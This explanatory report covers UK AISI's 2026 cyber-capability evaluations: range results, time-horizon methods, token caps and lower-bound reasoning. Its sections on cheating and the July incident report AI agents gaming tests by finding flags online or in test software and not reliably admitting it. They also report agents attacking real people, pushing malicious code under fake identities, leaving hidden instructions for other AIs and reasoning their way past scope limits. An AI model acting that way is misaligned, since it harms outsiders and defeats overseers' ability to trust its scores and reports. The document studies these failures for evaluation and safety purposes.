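A range that several models can finish no longer separates the best ones well, so AISI built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports results from the hardest range so far. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders didn't deliberately build in a route through it. Both OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

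GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). This result is consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%, which would still be a huge improvement on a model that always failed.

Thesis9 also reports that an error in the set-up gave the model a head start. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, the comparison between the models still holds, though the range was easier than AISI intended.

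Zero Energy clearly separates GPT-5.6 Sol from its two successors, but it can't show which successor is better because both always succeed. AISI could still compare how many tokens they use. Leaving out a planted route makes the test more realistic, but it probably also makes partial progress harder to score because there is no single intended path along which to count steps.

None of these tests measures whether a model can break into a company that is defending itself. After Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and agents faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm.

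Without alarms, a range may rank models in the wrong order. An agent that tries everything until something works can beat a more careful one, although defenders would notice it much sooner. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also argues that cyber evaluations should include active defenders. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Zero Energy included some of this, but had no security team watching. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public would not get the same results from the released versions.

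The NCSC nevertheless responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). This seems reasonable, since many real networks are also poorly monitored.

### How AISI estimates a time horizon

A range provides a lot of detail about one long job, but AISI has too few ranges to measure a trend. It measures trends by estimating each model's time horizon from its much larger set of short hacking tasks, mainly at an 80% success rate.

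The first step is to decide how long each task would take a human expert. AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. It then runs the model several times on every task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. In its usual form, the chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes is:

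p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b × log₂ t))

Here a sets how good the model is at one-minute tasks, and b sets how quickly its success rate falls each time the tasks double in length. The chance is 80% when a − b × log₂ t equals the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon T is given by:

log₂ T = (a − 1.39) / b

AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon at 16 minutes. A curve with a = 4.2 and b = 0.7, values invented to match that figure, gives a success rate of 94% on four-minute tasks, 80% on 16-minute tasks, 50% on tasks of about an hour and 20% on tasks of just over four hours. On this curve, the model's 50% horizon is four times as long as its 80% horizon.

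The tasks need to vary widely in length. If they all took about an hour, they would show how often the model succeeds at hour-long tasks, but not how its success rate changes with task length. For this reason, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, an independent study, combined five sets of tasks, from commands that take a person less than a minute to challenges that take several hours.

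AISI measures progress by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The independent study found a doubling time of about five months, and AISI calculated 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks.

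Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did far better than the February trend predicted. In May, AISI couldn't tell whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

### What the token cap does to the trend

For its May estimates, AISI gave every model 2.5 million tokens per task, one twentieth of what it had used in March to study larger budgets. AISI said the cap understated what models could do. It kept the cap so that old and new models could be compared, and because the best models succeeded too often without it for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

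Two months later, AISI estimated time horizons at several budgets, counting any run that hadn't succeeded within a budget as a failure. A low budget cuts off the longest tasks first, which lowers the measured success rate on those tasks and shortens the estimated horizon.

For one recent model, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon from about 40 minutes to about four hours. For the best current models, the horizon rose from roughly two hours to 14 hours. The trend in estimated horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher cap.

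If the trend is 60% steeper, the time horizon doubles 1.6 times as often, so the doubling time is divided by 1.6. AISI's February estimate of 4.7 months would become about 2.9 months.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025, 2.5 million tokens | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| February 2026, 2.5 million tokens | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| February 2026, made 60% steeper | 2.9 months | 17 times |

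The last row is only a rough guide because its inputs cover different periods. The 60% applies to models released in the year before July 2026, while the 4.7-month doubling time covers a period that began in late 2024 and ended before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the horizon at 2.5 million tokens had been doubling every four months over that year, the doubling time at the higher cap would be 2.5 months.

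By the same arithmetic, extra tokens lengthen the time horizon more now than they did a year ago. The horizon at 50 million tokens is now seven times as long as the one at 2.5 million. At the growth rates in the table, that ratio grew about 2.9-fold over the year, so it would have been only about 2.4 a year earlier.

There is a case for the smaller budget AISI used in May, because a fixed token cap treats every model alike and is cheap to repeat. Another fair comparison would hold the cost per task constant, since attackers pay in money. AISI notes that large budgets become more affordable as the price of tokens falls, so this comparison would allow newer models more tokens, and its trend would probably be steeper than the one at 2.5 million tokens.

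AISI now tests models at several budgets, so it could publish a doubling time for each. That would make it easier to see how much the cap affects the trend.

### When the tasks run out

The 14-hour estimate is also questionable because it relies on extending the fitted curve past the longest task in the set, which takes a human 12 hours.

An ordinary logistic fit estimates a model's time horizon from the task lengths at which the model starts to fail. If the model solves every task, a longer horizon always fits at least as well as a shorter one, so the estimate grows without limit. AISI's July method keeps the estimate finite by adding a penalty for extreme values. This may be how AISI could report a horizon at 50 million tokens after saying in May that removing the cap made horizons impossible to calculate. The choice of penalty can also affect the estimate.

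Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more. Even with the 2.5-million-token cap, Mythos Preview completed all six in every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five in every attempt. Once AISI removed the cap, GPT-5.5 also completed the sixth in every attempt.

Repeating these tasks wouldn't help much. Suppose a model can always solve 61% of tasks of this length and can never solve the others. It would still have about a 5% chance of being given six tasks it can solve. A perfect score on six tasks therefore can't firmly rule out a success rate below 80% at this length, and it doesn't show where the model would start to fail on longer tasks.

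The perfect scores are also hard to reconcile with AISI's July estimate of a two-hour horizon at the same cap, because a model with that horizon should succeed less than 80% of the time on eight-hour tasks. The mismatch may be partly because the estimate comes from a trend fitted to several models, and the newest models are well above that trend.

Another possibility is that the longest tasks aren't the hardest. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview still failed in 27% of attempts at AISI's expert-level tasks with 50 million tokens. If many of a model's failures are on short tasks that need rare knowledge, its success rate hardly depends on task length, and b is close to zero. Because the formula divides by b, tiny changes in the scores then change the horizon a lot. With b = 0.1, raising a from 2 to 2.1 improves the success rate on one-minute tasks by only one percentage point but doubles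 the horizon, from 70 minutes to 140.

A reasonable number of tasks that take humans 20, 40 or 80 hours would show where the newest models begin to fail, so AISI could measure the time horizon directly instead of extrapolating it. These tasks would also show whether success rates fall gradually or suddenly as tasks get longer.

Longer tasks also need larger token budgets, or the cap will again determine the result. AISI estimates that a week's work would take billions of tokens. On MirrorCode, a test by Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks.

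A billion tokens cost about $850 at the price of AISI's runs with Opus on The Last Ones. Five attempts at each of 20 tasks, with a billion tokens per attempt, would therefore cost about $85,000 per model. The newest models may need far fewer tokens, since Mythos Preview completed tasks of eight to 12 hours with under 2.5 million.

Measuring how long people take could be harder than paying for the tokens. If three experts each tried 20 tasks of 40 hours, they would need 2,400 hours, more than a year's work for one person. AISI has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks, and expert estimates can be very inaccurate. Its estimate for The Last Ones rose from 14 hours in March to 20 in April. Overestimating every task by that proportion would lengthen every horizon by about 40% and leave the doubling time unchanged. Overestimating only the longest tasks, which only the newest models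 can solve, would make progress look faster than it was.

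## Cheating and an incident during cyber tests

Tight budgets, refusals and broken tools all make an agent's score too low. A score can also be too high, because an automated scorer checks only whether the agent submitted the right flag. An agent that finds the answer online, or extracts it from the testing software, gets the same score as one that broke into the target.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (21 July 2026) defines cheating as using an out-of-scope or forbidden action to reach the goal by a route the task shouldn't permit, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. Because AISI's hacking tasks require agents to break into machines, the same action can be the right solution against one machine and cheating against another.

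### Five models, 475 runs each

AISI examined hacking runs by five models and found that all of them sometimes tried to cheat, although it hadn't prompted them to. It published the rates as a chart. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* both give the percentages below. The Decoder also gives the count for GPT-5.4, and the other counts follow from the percentages.

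| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | Share of 475 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 7.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is about three standard errors if the runs are independent, so it is probably real. Gaps between neighbouring models could easily be noise. AISI saw no clear link between cheating and capability, and thinks a developer's training methods matter more. That is plausible, but five models from two companies are too few to tell.

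AISI used a language model to check each run for cheating. It revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much the monitor missed by testing it on cheating that people had found by hand. Because the monitor may still miss some cheating, AISI treats the measured rates as lower bounds. They are lower bounds only if the misses outnumber the false alarms. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of runs, and the monitor catches 80% of those but also flags 3% of the honest runs. The measured rate would be 10.7%, slightly above the true rate.

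The agents searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, and probed the testing software for answers. Some tried several methods in one run.

When asked about their cheating afterwards, the models didn't reliably admit to it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning didn't reliably reveal the cheating either. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases. In other runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

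All these figures count attempts to cheat, which often fail. AISI has people review the transcripts behind every capability score it publishes, and to the best of its knowledge, none of those scores includes a successful cheat. It can't rule out a cheat that both the monitor and the reviewers missed.

### What cheating does to a pass rate

Suppose an agent makes 200 attempts at easy tasks and 200 at hard ones. It cheats in 50 attempts, 40 of them at hard tasks. Cheating gets it the flag 30 times, including 25 times at hard tasks. When it doesn't cheat, it succeeds in 152 of 190 attempts at easy tasks and 16 of 160 at hard ones.

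| Treatment of the 50 cheating runs | All tasks | Hard tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count the 30 flags as successes | 198/400 = 49.5% | 41/200 = 20.5% |
| Count all 50 runs as failures | 168/400 = 42% | 16/200 = 8% |
| Remove all 50 runs | 168/350 = 48% | 16/160 = 10% |

Counting the cheating runs doubles the success rate on the hard tasks, which matter most for judging danger. Over the whole suite, removing those runs lowers the score by only 1.5 points, partly because the remaining attempts are mostly at easy tasks. Dropping refusals causes the same bias.

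Counting every cheating run as a failure understates an agent's ability if it took the shortcut only because it was quicker, while removing those runs overstates its ability if it tends to cheat when stuck, which seems likely. As with refusals, the remedy is to close the shortcut and repeat every attempt at the affected tasks. Until then, testers could publish the score calculated both ways. Cheating has already significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

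Pass@10 makes cheating a bigger problem because a single stolen flag in ten attempts marks a task as solved. If an agent can never solve a task honestly but cheats successfully in 5% of attempts, it has a 40% chance of getting credit within ten attempts. Extra attempts and bigger budgets draw out more of an agent's skill, but they also give it more chances to cheat. A score that includes undetected cheating is no longer a lower bound on hacking skill.

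A run in which an agent cheats can still be evidence of danger. An agent that breaks into the testing software, for example, has shown some hacking ability. It makes sense to leave the break-in out of the score for the intended task and report it separately.

### The July incident

AISI's cheating study also describes a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible. One model kept trying, and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI thought the attempt could have succeeded against weaker systems, and tightened its security.

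AISI's security team discovered a more serious case on 28 July, a week after AISI published the study, when it noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report*, from 4 August, says that agents had spent up to four days taking action against real people and organisations. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of finding out.

The agents were working on a hacking challenge that AISI was using to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. AISI had run seven models 122 times in total. It had given them internet access, partly to let them download tools and partly because a human attacker would have it. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, so that the filters wouldn't hide what the models could do. Neither choice was unusual for a test of maximum capability.

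| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. Agents also sent harmful material to real people and left hidden instructions meant for other AI systems. One agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left.

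The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though some actions had limited effects. It admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented worse outcomes. AISI worked with GitHub, where much of this happened, to remove what the agents had left and notify the users they had approached.

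Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs, but that isn't a good estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. The runs weren't independent, because some agents built on the work of earlier ones, and most of the actions came from a single line of activity.

AISI gave several causes. The agent was persistent and the task was hard. In some runs, AISI had also set up the prompt wrongly, so the agent believed it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task. Some agents with correct instructions also went beyond the task, so this can't be the whole explanation. AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. It also hadn't built real-time monitoring of the runs. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models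 improved.

AISI had left a way out of the sandbox open, so the agents didn't have to break out. That makes the incident less alarming as a sign of hacking skill, but AISI's earlier case had already shown that a model stuck on an impossible task might act outside the test.

### Did the model think its targets were real?

Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it had good reason to believe they were, the fault was mostly in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this question for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

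The researchers began with the agent's compaction summaries and made their wording neutral. The originals had described real people in words such as "persona" and "sim", which presented a guess as fact to any agent reading them. The researchers then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Finally, they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools or asked it directly about the maintainer and the rules.

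After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it carried on with the task, it continued the attack in each of 25 runs, even with all 16 clarifications. So the misleading summaries don't explain its behaviour.

When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs, down from all 25. They found this concerning, and it is a poor result for a safety measure. But the size of the drop suggests that a clear prohibition in the original instructions might have prevented much of the trouble.

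They conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", arriving at whatever belief allowed it to finish the task. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such a file. Every clearly invalid argument they found, from any model, supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the maintainer was real and there are naturally more bad arguments for a false conclusion than for a true one. A matching test with a simulated maintainer would help. Stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 used bad arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, which a lack of ability can't explain.

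The problem occurred in more than one model. The researchers also tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges, each starting with a record of failed attempts, and measured how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempt | Main reason given for holding back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
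| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero rate is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model that holds back only for practical reasons may go further once it is more capable. Opus 4.8's rate may be too low, as scores in capability tests can be, because the researchers ran these challenges without compaction and the model filled its context window in 153 of 200 runs.

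The improvement in Anthropic's later models is hard to interpret because they suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. They may behave better only when they think someone is checking. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may not show what it would do on the real internet.

### What containment costs

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute could resume most of its testing. AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also notes that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's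 cyber testing.

The internet controls are the clearest change to how AISI draws out capability. An agent that can't download a tool or look up a known flaw may fail a task that a real attacker could complete with the same model. But the agent also can't search for the solution, so some of the fall in scores would be welcome. If a model's success rate fell from 50% to 44%, testers would need to check how many of the lost successes had relied on legitimate tools and how many on cheating.

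AISI can recover some of the lost capability by installing common tools in advance or keeping copies of outside services inside the sandbox. This takes work, and testers have to guess what an agent will need. A copy may also be unconvincing, and an agent that notices it is in a simulation may be quicker to treat everyone it encounters as a legitimate target.

Live monitoring can lower scores too, if it stops runs by mistake. If a monitor wrongly halted an agent at one step in 1,000, it would interrupt about 5% of 50-step runs but 39% of 500-step runs. This would mainly affect the long attacks that cyber ranges are meant to measure. Letting an agent continue after a blocked action would avoid most of the problem.

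As one of its promised changes, AISI is adding checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. This should raise scores by removing failures unrelated to skill, and it also removes one of the pressures to cheat.

The three changes did not include switching the classifiers back on, and AISI still had the models' cyber safeguards off in the Zero Energy tests it reported in December. This is reasonable if the containment works, but it leaves more of the protection to the sandbox. AISI (2026) accepts this, arguing that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

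Deciding to keep agents offline doesn't ensure that they are. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests that Anthropic believed had no internet connection. The instructions described an offline simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the cases because it left out a set of runs that also had internet access.

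AISI already had fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations, so the new controls probably affect its range scores most. A model tested on a range in June and another tested in November may differ in internet access as well as skill, so progress between them could look slower than it was. Rerunning an older model under the new controls would show how much they change its score, but they may lower newer models' scores more because those models are better at using what they find online.

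## When a score is a lower bound on capability

If an agent has broken into a test network, the model behind it can break into that network. If the agent has failed, the model may still be able to do it with a better prompt, a bigger budget or a few more attempts. For this reason evaluators often call a score a lower bound, meaning that the model can do at least this much and possibly more. The argument has four premises:

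1. The agent solved the task.
2. It solved the task legitimately, without cheating.
3. The task measures the skill that the testers say it measures.
4. A better set-up could only add successes.

The last premise holds even though changes that usually help can sometimes hurt. For example, McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a large token budget into ten short runs raised the average score on TerminalBench but lowered Opus 4.6's. The premise still holds because someone who wants the most from a model can undo a change that hurts and go back to the set-up that worked.

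But that person needs access to the same set-up. AISI sometimes tests a version of a model that differs from the public one or has different safeguards. In the Zero Energy tests, for example, AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards. So a lower bound on what the tested model can do may be higher than what the public product can do.

### From one task to a benchmark

One legitimate success on a task shows that the model can solve it in at least one set-up, unless the agent could have guessed the answer.

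For a benchmark, let pᵢ(s) be the agent's chance of solving task i with set-up s, which includes the prompt, tools, scaffold and budget. If the testers used set-up s₀, then:

average of pᵢ(s₀) ≤ best average that any one set-up can reach ≤ average of the best pᵢ(s) for each task

Suppose a benchmark has four tasks. One set-up always solves tasks A and B and nothing else, and another does the same for B and C. Each scores 50%, but someone who picks the right set-up for each task solves 75%. An attacker with a single target can choose the set-up that works on it, so 75% is the better guide to the danger.

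These inequalities apply to the true chances of success. Testers have only a score from a limited number of attempts, and that score can be above the true average.

### How AISI's wording changed

In the December 2024 joint report on o1, UK AISI wrote that it was "not able to provide an assessment of the ceiling of capabilities". Its time was limited, and it had tested only one kind of agent, without tailoring that agent to individual tasks. It also knew of other agent frameworks that might have drawn out more of o1's capabilities.

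A year later, in its Frontier AI Trends Report, AISI said it "may be underestimating the ceiling of capabilities", particularly where someone is trying to misuse a model. It often couldn't fine-tune the models, didn't give them as much computation as possible, and didn't always experiment with scaffolds built for the task, whereas a determined attacker might do all three.

The 2026 publications are more definite. In May, AISI said that its cap of 2.5 million tokens had led it to understate what the best models could do. In June, McFadyen and colleagues described their results as a lower bound on what simple, reproducible methods can elicit. They used the term "budget-censored lower bounds" for scores still rising when the tokens ran out. Statisticians call data censored when observation stops too early, as when a medical study ends while some patients are still alive.

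In July, AISI wrote that if a model's capability curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is a lower bound. The rise is evidence that more tokens would increase the score. But a score from a flat curve is also a lower bound, because a flat curve shows only that more tokens in the same set-up wouldn't help much. On HealthBench, every model's curve levelled off early, yet ten short runs scored far higher than one long run with the same total budget.

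AISI first said that it didn't know the upper limit of the models' capabilities, then said that its scores were probably too low, and later measured the effect of one cause, limited token budgets. It has good evidence on this cause, since larger budgets raised success in both older and newer models in tests it reported in March. It has published much less on how far fine-tuning or a specialised scaffold would raise its hacking scores.

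### How a score can be too high

A model may have seen a task's solution during training. McFadyen and colleagues warn that this may have happened with newer models and the public FrontierMath problems. Of the 47 hacking challenges that AISI used for o1, 15 came from a public competition. If a model solved 24 of the 47, including four public ones that it solved only from memory, it would score 51%, compared with 43% without those four. Testers can guard against this by reporting scores on the private tasks separately.

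A task may also fail to measure the skill it is labelled with. In the o1 tests, the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved a challenge called "trading game", which AISI's experts had rated at practitioner level (three to ten years' professional experience). This doesn't show that the model could do a practitioner's job, and US AISI and UK AISI warned that the tasks might not reflect the real work of people at each level.

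Labels can also make a score too low. The "Chroot Jail" challenge requires both networking and exploitation skills, so a model that is good at networking may fail it because it is weak at exploitation. Its networking score will then understate its networking ability, which is consistent with the score being a lower bound.

An undetected cheat undermines the argument more directly, and all five models in AISI's study sometimes tried to cheat, as The Next Web reported.

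Testers can also inflate a score by trying many set-ups and reporting the best. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on one task, ten times each, and the true success rate is 20% for every prompt. There is a 92% chance that at least one prompt will succeed four or more times, giving a measured rate at least double the true one. The team can correct this by running the best-scoring prompt again and reporting only the new attempts.

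### Three successes in ten attempts

Luck can make a score too high even if the team tries only one set-up. GPT-5.5 finished the simulated network attack "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts. If those successes were legitimate, they prove that the model can finish the attack, but not that it can do so at least 30% of the time.

A model with a true success rate of 20% would still succeed three or more times in ten attempts about 32% of the time. Testers can express the range of plausible rates as a 95% confidence interval, which for three successes in ten attempts runs from 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, the chance of three or more successes would be about 2.5%, and if it were 65%, the chance of three or fewer would be about the same.

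| Successes | Observed rate | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 0.3% to 45% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 21% to 40% |

A careful tester would therefore give 7% as the lower bound on GPT-5.5's success rate. The observed rate is the best single estimate, but such estimates are too high about as often as too low.

Averaging over many tasks reduces the problem, but the bound depends on which tasks the claim covers. US AISI's average for o1 on Cybench was 34.5% per attempt, with a standard error of 7.1 percentage points. If the claim is about similar hacking challenges in general, the lower end of the 95% interval is about 21%. If it is about only the 40 challenges in the test, the lower end is about 33%. o1 solved most of those challenges either every time or never, so its average would change little if the test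 were repeated.

### Gaps and growth rates

A lower bound for each of two models gives no bound on the gap between them. Suppose model A scores 60% and model B scores 40%. If better agents would raise A to 65% and B to 75%, then B is the more capable model. To show that A is ahead by some minimum amount, testers need a lower bound for A and an upper bound for B:

A's capability − B's capability ≥ A's lower bound − B's upper bound

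UK AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months. Its set-up probably underestimated the open models slightly, but its limits on tokens and attempts may also have held back the closed models, so the true gap could be shorter or longer.

Growth rates have the same problem. In this invented example, testers measure the time horizons of two models released a year apart:

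| | Older model | Newer model | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measured | 10 minutes | 40 minutes | 6 months |
| If both can really do twice as much | 20 minutes | 80 minutes | 6 months |
| If only the older model can do more | 20 minutes | 40 minutes | 12 months |
| If only the newer model can do more | 10 minutes | 160 minutes | 3 months |

Every measured horizon in the table is a valid lower bound, but the true doubling time could be half or twice the measured one. The measured doubling time would be exactly right if the tests understated both models' horizons by the same proportion.

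In the Trends Report, AISI called its eight-month doubling time for hacking tasks "an estimated upper bound", meaning that progress was at least that fast. That claim requires evidence that the tests understate newer models' capabilities at least as much as older models', because lower-bound scores alone don't establish it.

AISI later found that the trend was about 60% steeper with a larger token budget. The Trends Report notes that, for some models released before 2025, AISI tested a later version but plotted it at the original release date. This can make the early models look better than they were, and progress look slower.

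But some evidence points the other way. In AISI's 2025 transcript study, older models more often gave up or failed to call a tool, so a better agent might have helped them more than the newer ones. Newer models are also more likely to have trained on the answers to public benchmarks. AISI's later estimate of 4.7 months suggests that eight months was too long, but AISI couldn't have known this from the lower-bound argument alone.

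McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at the same budget, over a wide range of budgets. This removes one unfair difference, but the agent can still suit one model better than another.

### Showing that a model can't do something

A lower bound is enough to justify alarm, but not to show that a model is safe. Suppose officials think a model becomes dangerous once it can solve 20% of a set of tasks. If it clearly solves 30%, they don't need to know how much more it could do. If it solves 10%, they would still need an upper bound below 20% to conclude that it is safe. US AISI and UK AISI accordingly told readers of the o1 report not to treat its results as a sign that the model was safe to release.

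People still take reassurance from low scores. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* (November 2024) points out that anyone who cites a capability test to show that a system is safe is implicitly arguing that the system isn't capable of serious harm. A safety case is a structured argument, common in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The full template, written by AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out the unstated premises behind the claim that a system isn't capable of serious harm through hacking.

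The template starts with a specific danger, such as a person with some technical knowledge but little hacking skill using the model to attack critical infrastructure. It then names capture-the-flag tasks that stand in for that attack and sets a score the model must stay below. Developers begin with the attacks that require the least skill, since a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones.

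A low score supports the conclusion only if several other things are true. Among them, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, include these, though some of the examples of failure below are not theirs:

| Premise | How it could fail |
| --- | --- |
| The tasks are a good stand-in for the real attack | A developer eager to release the model picks tasks it does badly on |
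| The threshold marks the point where the model becomes useful to attackers | Nobody has measured how well people do on the tasks without AI |
| The tests cover the ways people would use the model | Testers study people chatting with it, but an attacker builds an agent |
| The results contain no serious errors | A broken sandbox makes solvable tasks impossible |
| The elicitation was good enough for the attacker in question | A government trains the model on its own secret list of vulnerabilities |

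The argument also has to assume that the model isn't underperforming on purpose.

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest that future work could assign probabilities instead. If these six premises were independent and each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all six are true would be about 74%.

How thoroughly testers should draw out a model's capabilities depends on the attacker they are considering. A modest effort may be enough for an unskilled attacker. For the most capable attackers, testers should keep improving the prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning on practice tasks until odd failures stop and further work brings little improvement. AISI's tests often fall short of this because of the limits it listed in the Trends Report, so a low score from AISI can't support a claim that a well-resourced attacker couldn't get the model to do the task without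 further evidence. The template is still realistic because it is meant for developers, who can fine-tune their own models.

Even excellent elicitation may miss something that an attacker finds later. Goemans and colleagues therefore propose setting the threshold conservatively, so that a model can improve somewhat after release without becoming dangerous. It is hard to know how much room to leave. In an example AISI gave in March 2026, a model solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Suppose the danger begins at 25%, and a developer sets the threshold at 10% to leave a 15-point margin. The model would pass easily when tested with 2 million tokens, but it would be dangerous with 50 million.

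Developers can also try to find the worst case directly. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) describes training the company's open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For hacking, OpenAI trained the model on capture-the-flag challenges in a coding environment for agents. The trained model still did worse than o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of biological risk.

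This is much stronger evidence than a test of the ordinary model, because it includes the kind of training that AISI often can't do. It is still a lower bound, though a higher one, because it shows the most that one team achieved. OpenAI can treat it as an upper bound only if it assumes that nobody else will train the model much better.

AISI thought in 2024 that inability arguments worked well for systems with low enough capabilities, and that confidence in them should fall as scores approached the threshold. For hacking, the best models are now well past that point. Two models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, so their developer can hardly argue that they are incapable of serious attacks and has to rely on safeguards. AISI expected that safeguard arguments would usually still need some claim of inability, for example that the model isn't capable enough to cause harm intentionally,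 so even better safeguards don't remove the need for upper bounds on capability.

### Can a lower bound be wrong?

One objection is that "lower bound" can excuse poor work. Suppose a tester uses a bad prompt, allows one short attempt per task and gets a score of 2%. If someone else later gets 60% from the same model, the tester can truthfully say that 2% was a lower bound, but 0% would have been one too. An institute could repeatedly underestimate models this way without ever having to admit a mistake.

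Others can check a lower bound when testers publish how they obtained it. If a model scored 18% with 10 million tokens per attempt in a named agent, another team can repeat the test, provided it can get the tasks. A curve of scores against budget also gives them a prediction to check. If the score has risen by five points with each doubling of the budget, the next doubling should add roughly five more, and anyone with enough money can test that. AISI says it now reports results at several budgets partly so that people can tell a weak model from a test with too few resources.

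This reply only partly answers the objection, because a curve shows the effect of the token budget but not of faults in the agent. If a tool is broken, the score may stay near zero however many tokens the agent gets, and only the transcripts will show why. Outsiders also can't repeat most of AISI's hacking tests, because the tasks are private.

AISI could deal with some of this by keeping a public record of how much later elicitation raised its original scores. If other teams, or AISI six months later, usually gained only two or three points on the same tasks, officials could treat a low score as fairly good evidence of low ability. If they often gained 30 points, the original scores would still be true lower bounds but would be of little use in deciding whether a model is safe. For the private tasks, a partner such as CAISI could run its own agent on a sample and publish only the difference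 in scores.

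## How METR, Apollo Research and Irregular compare

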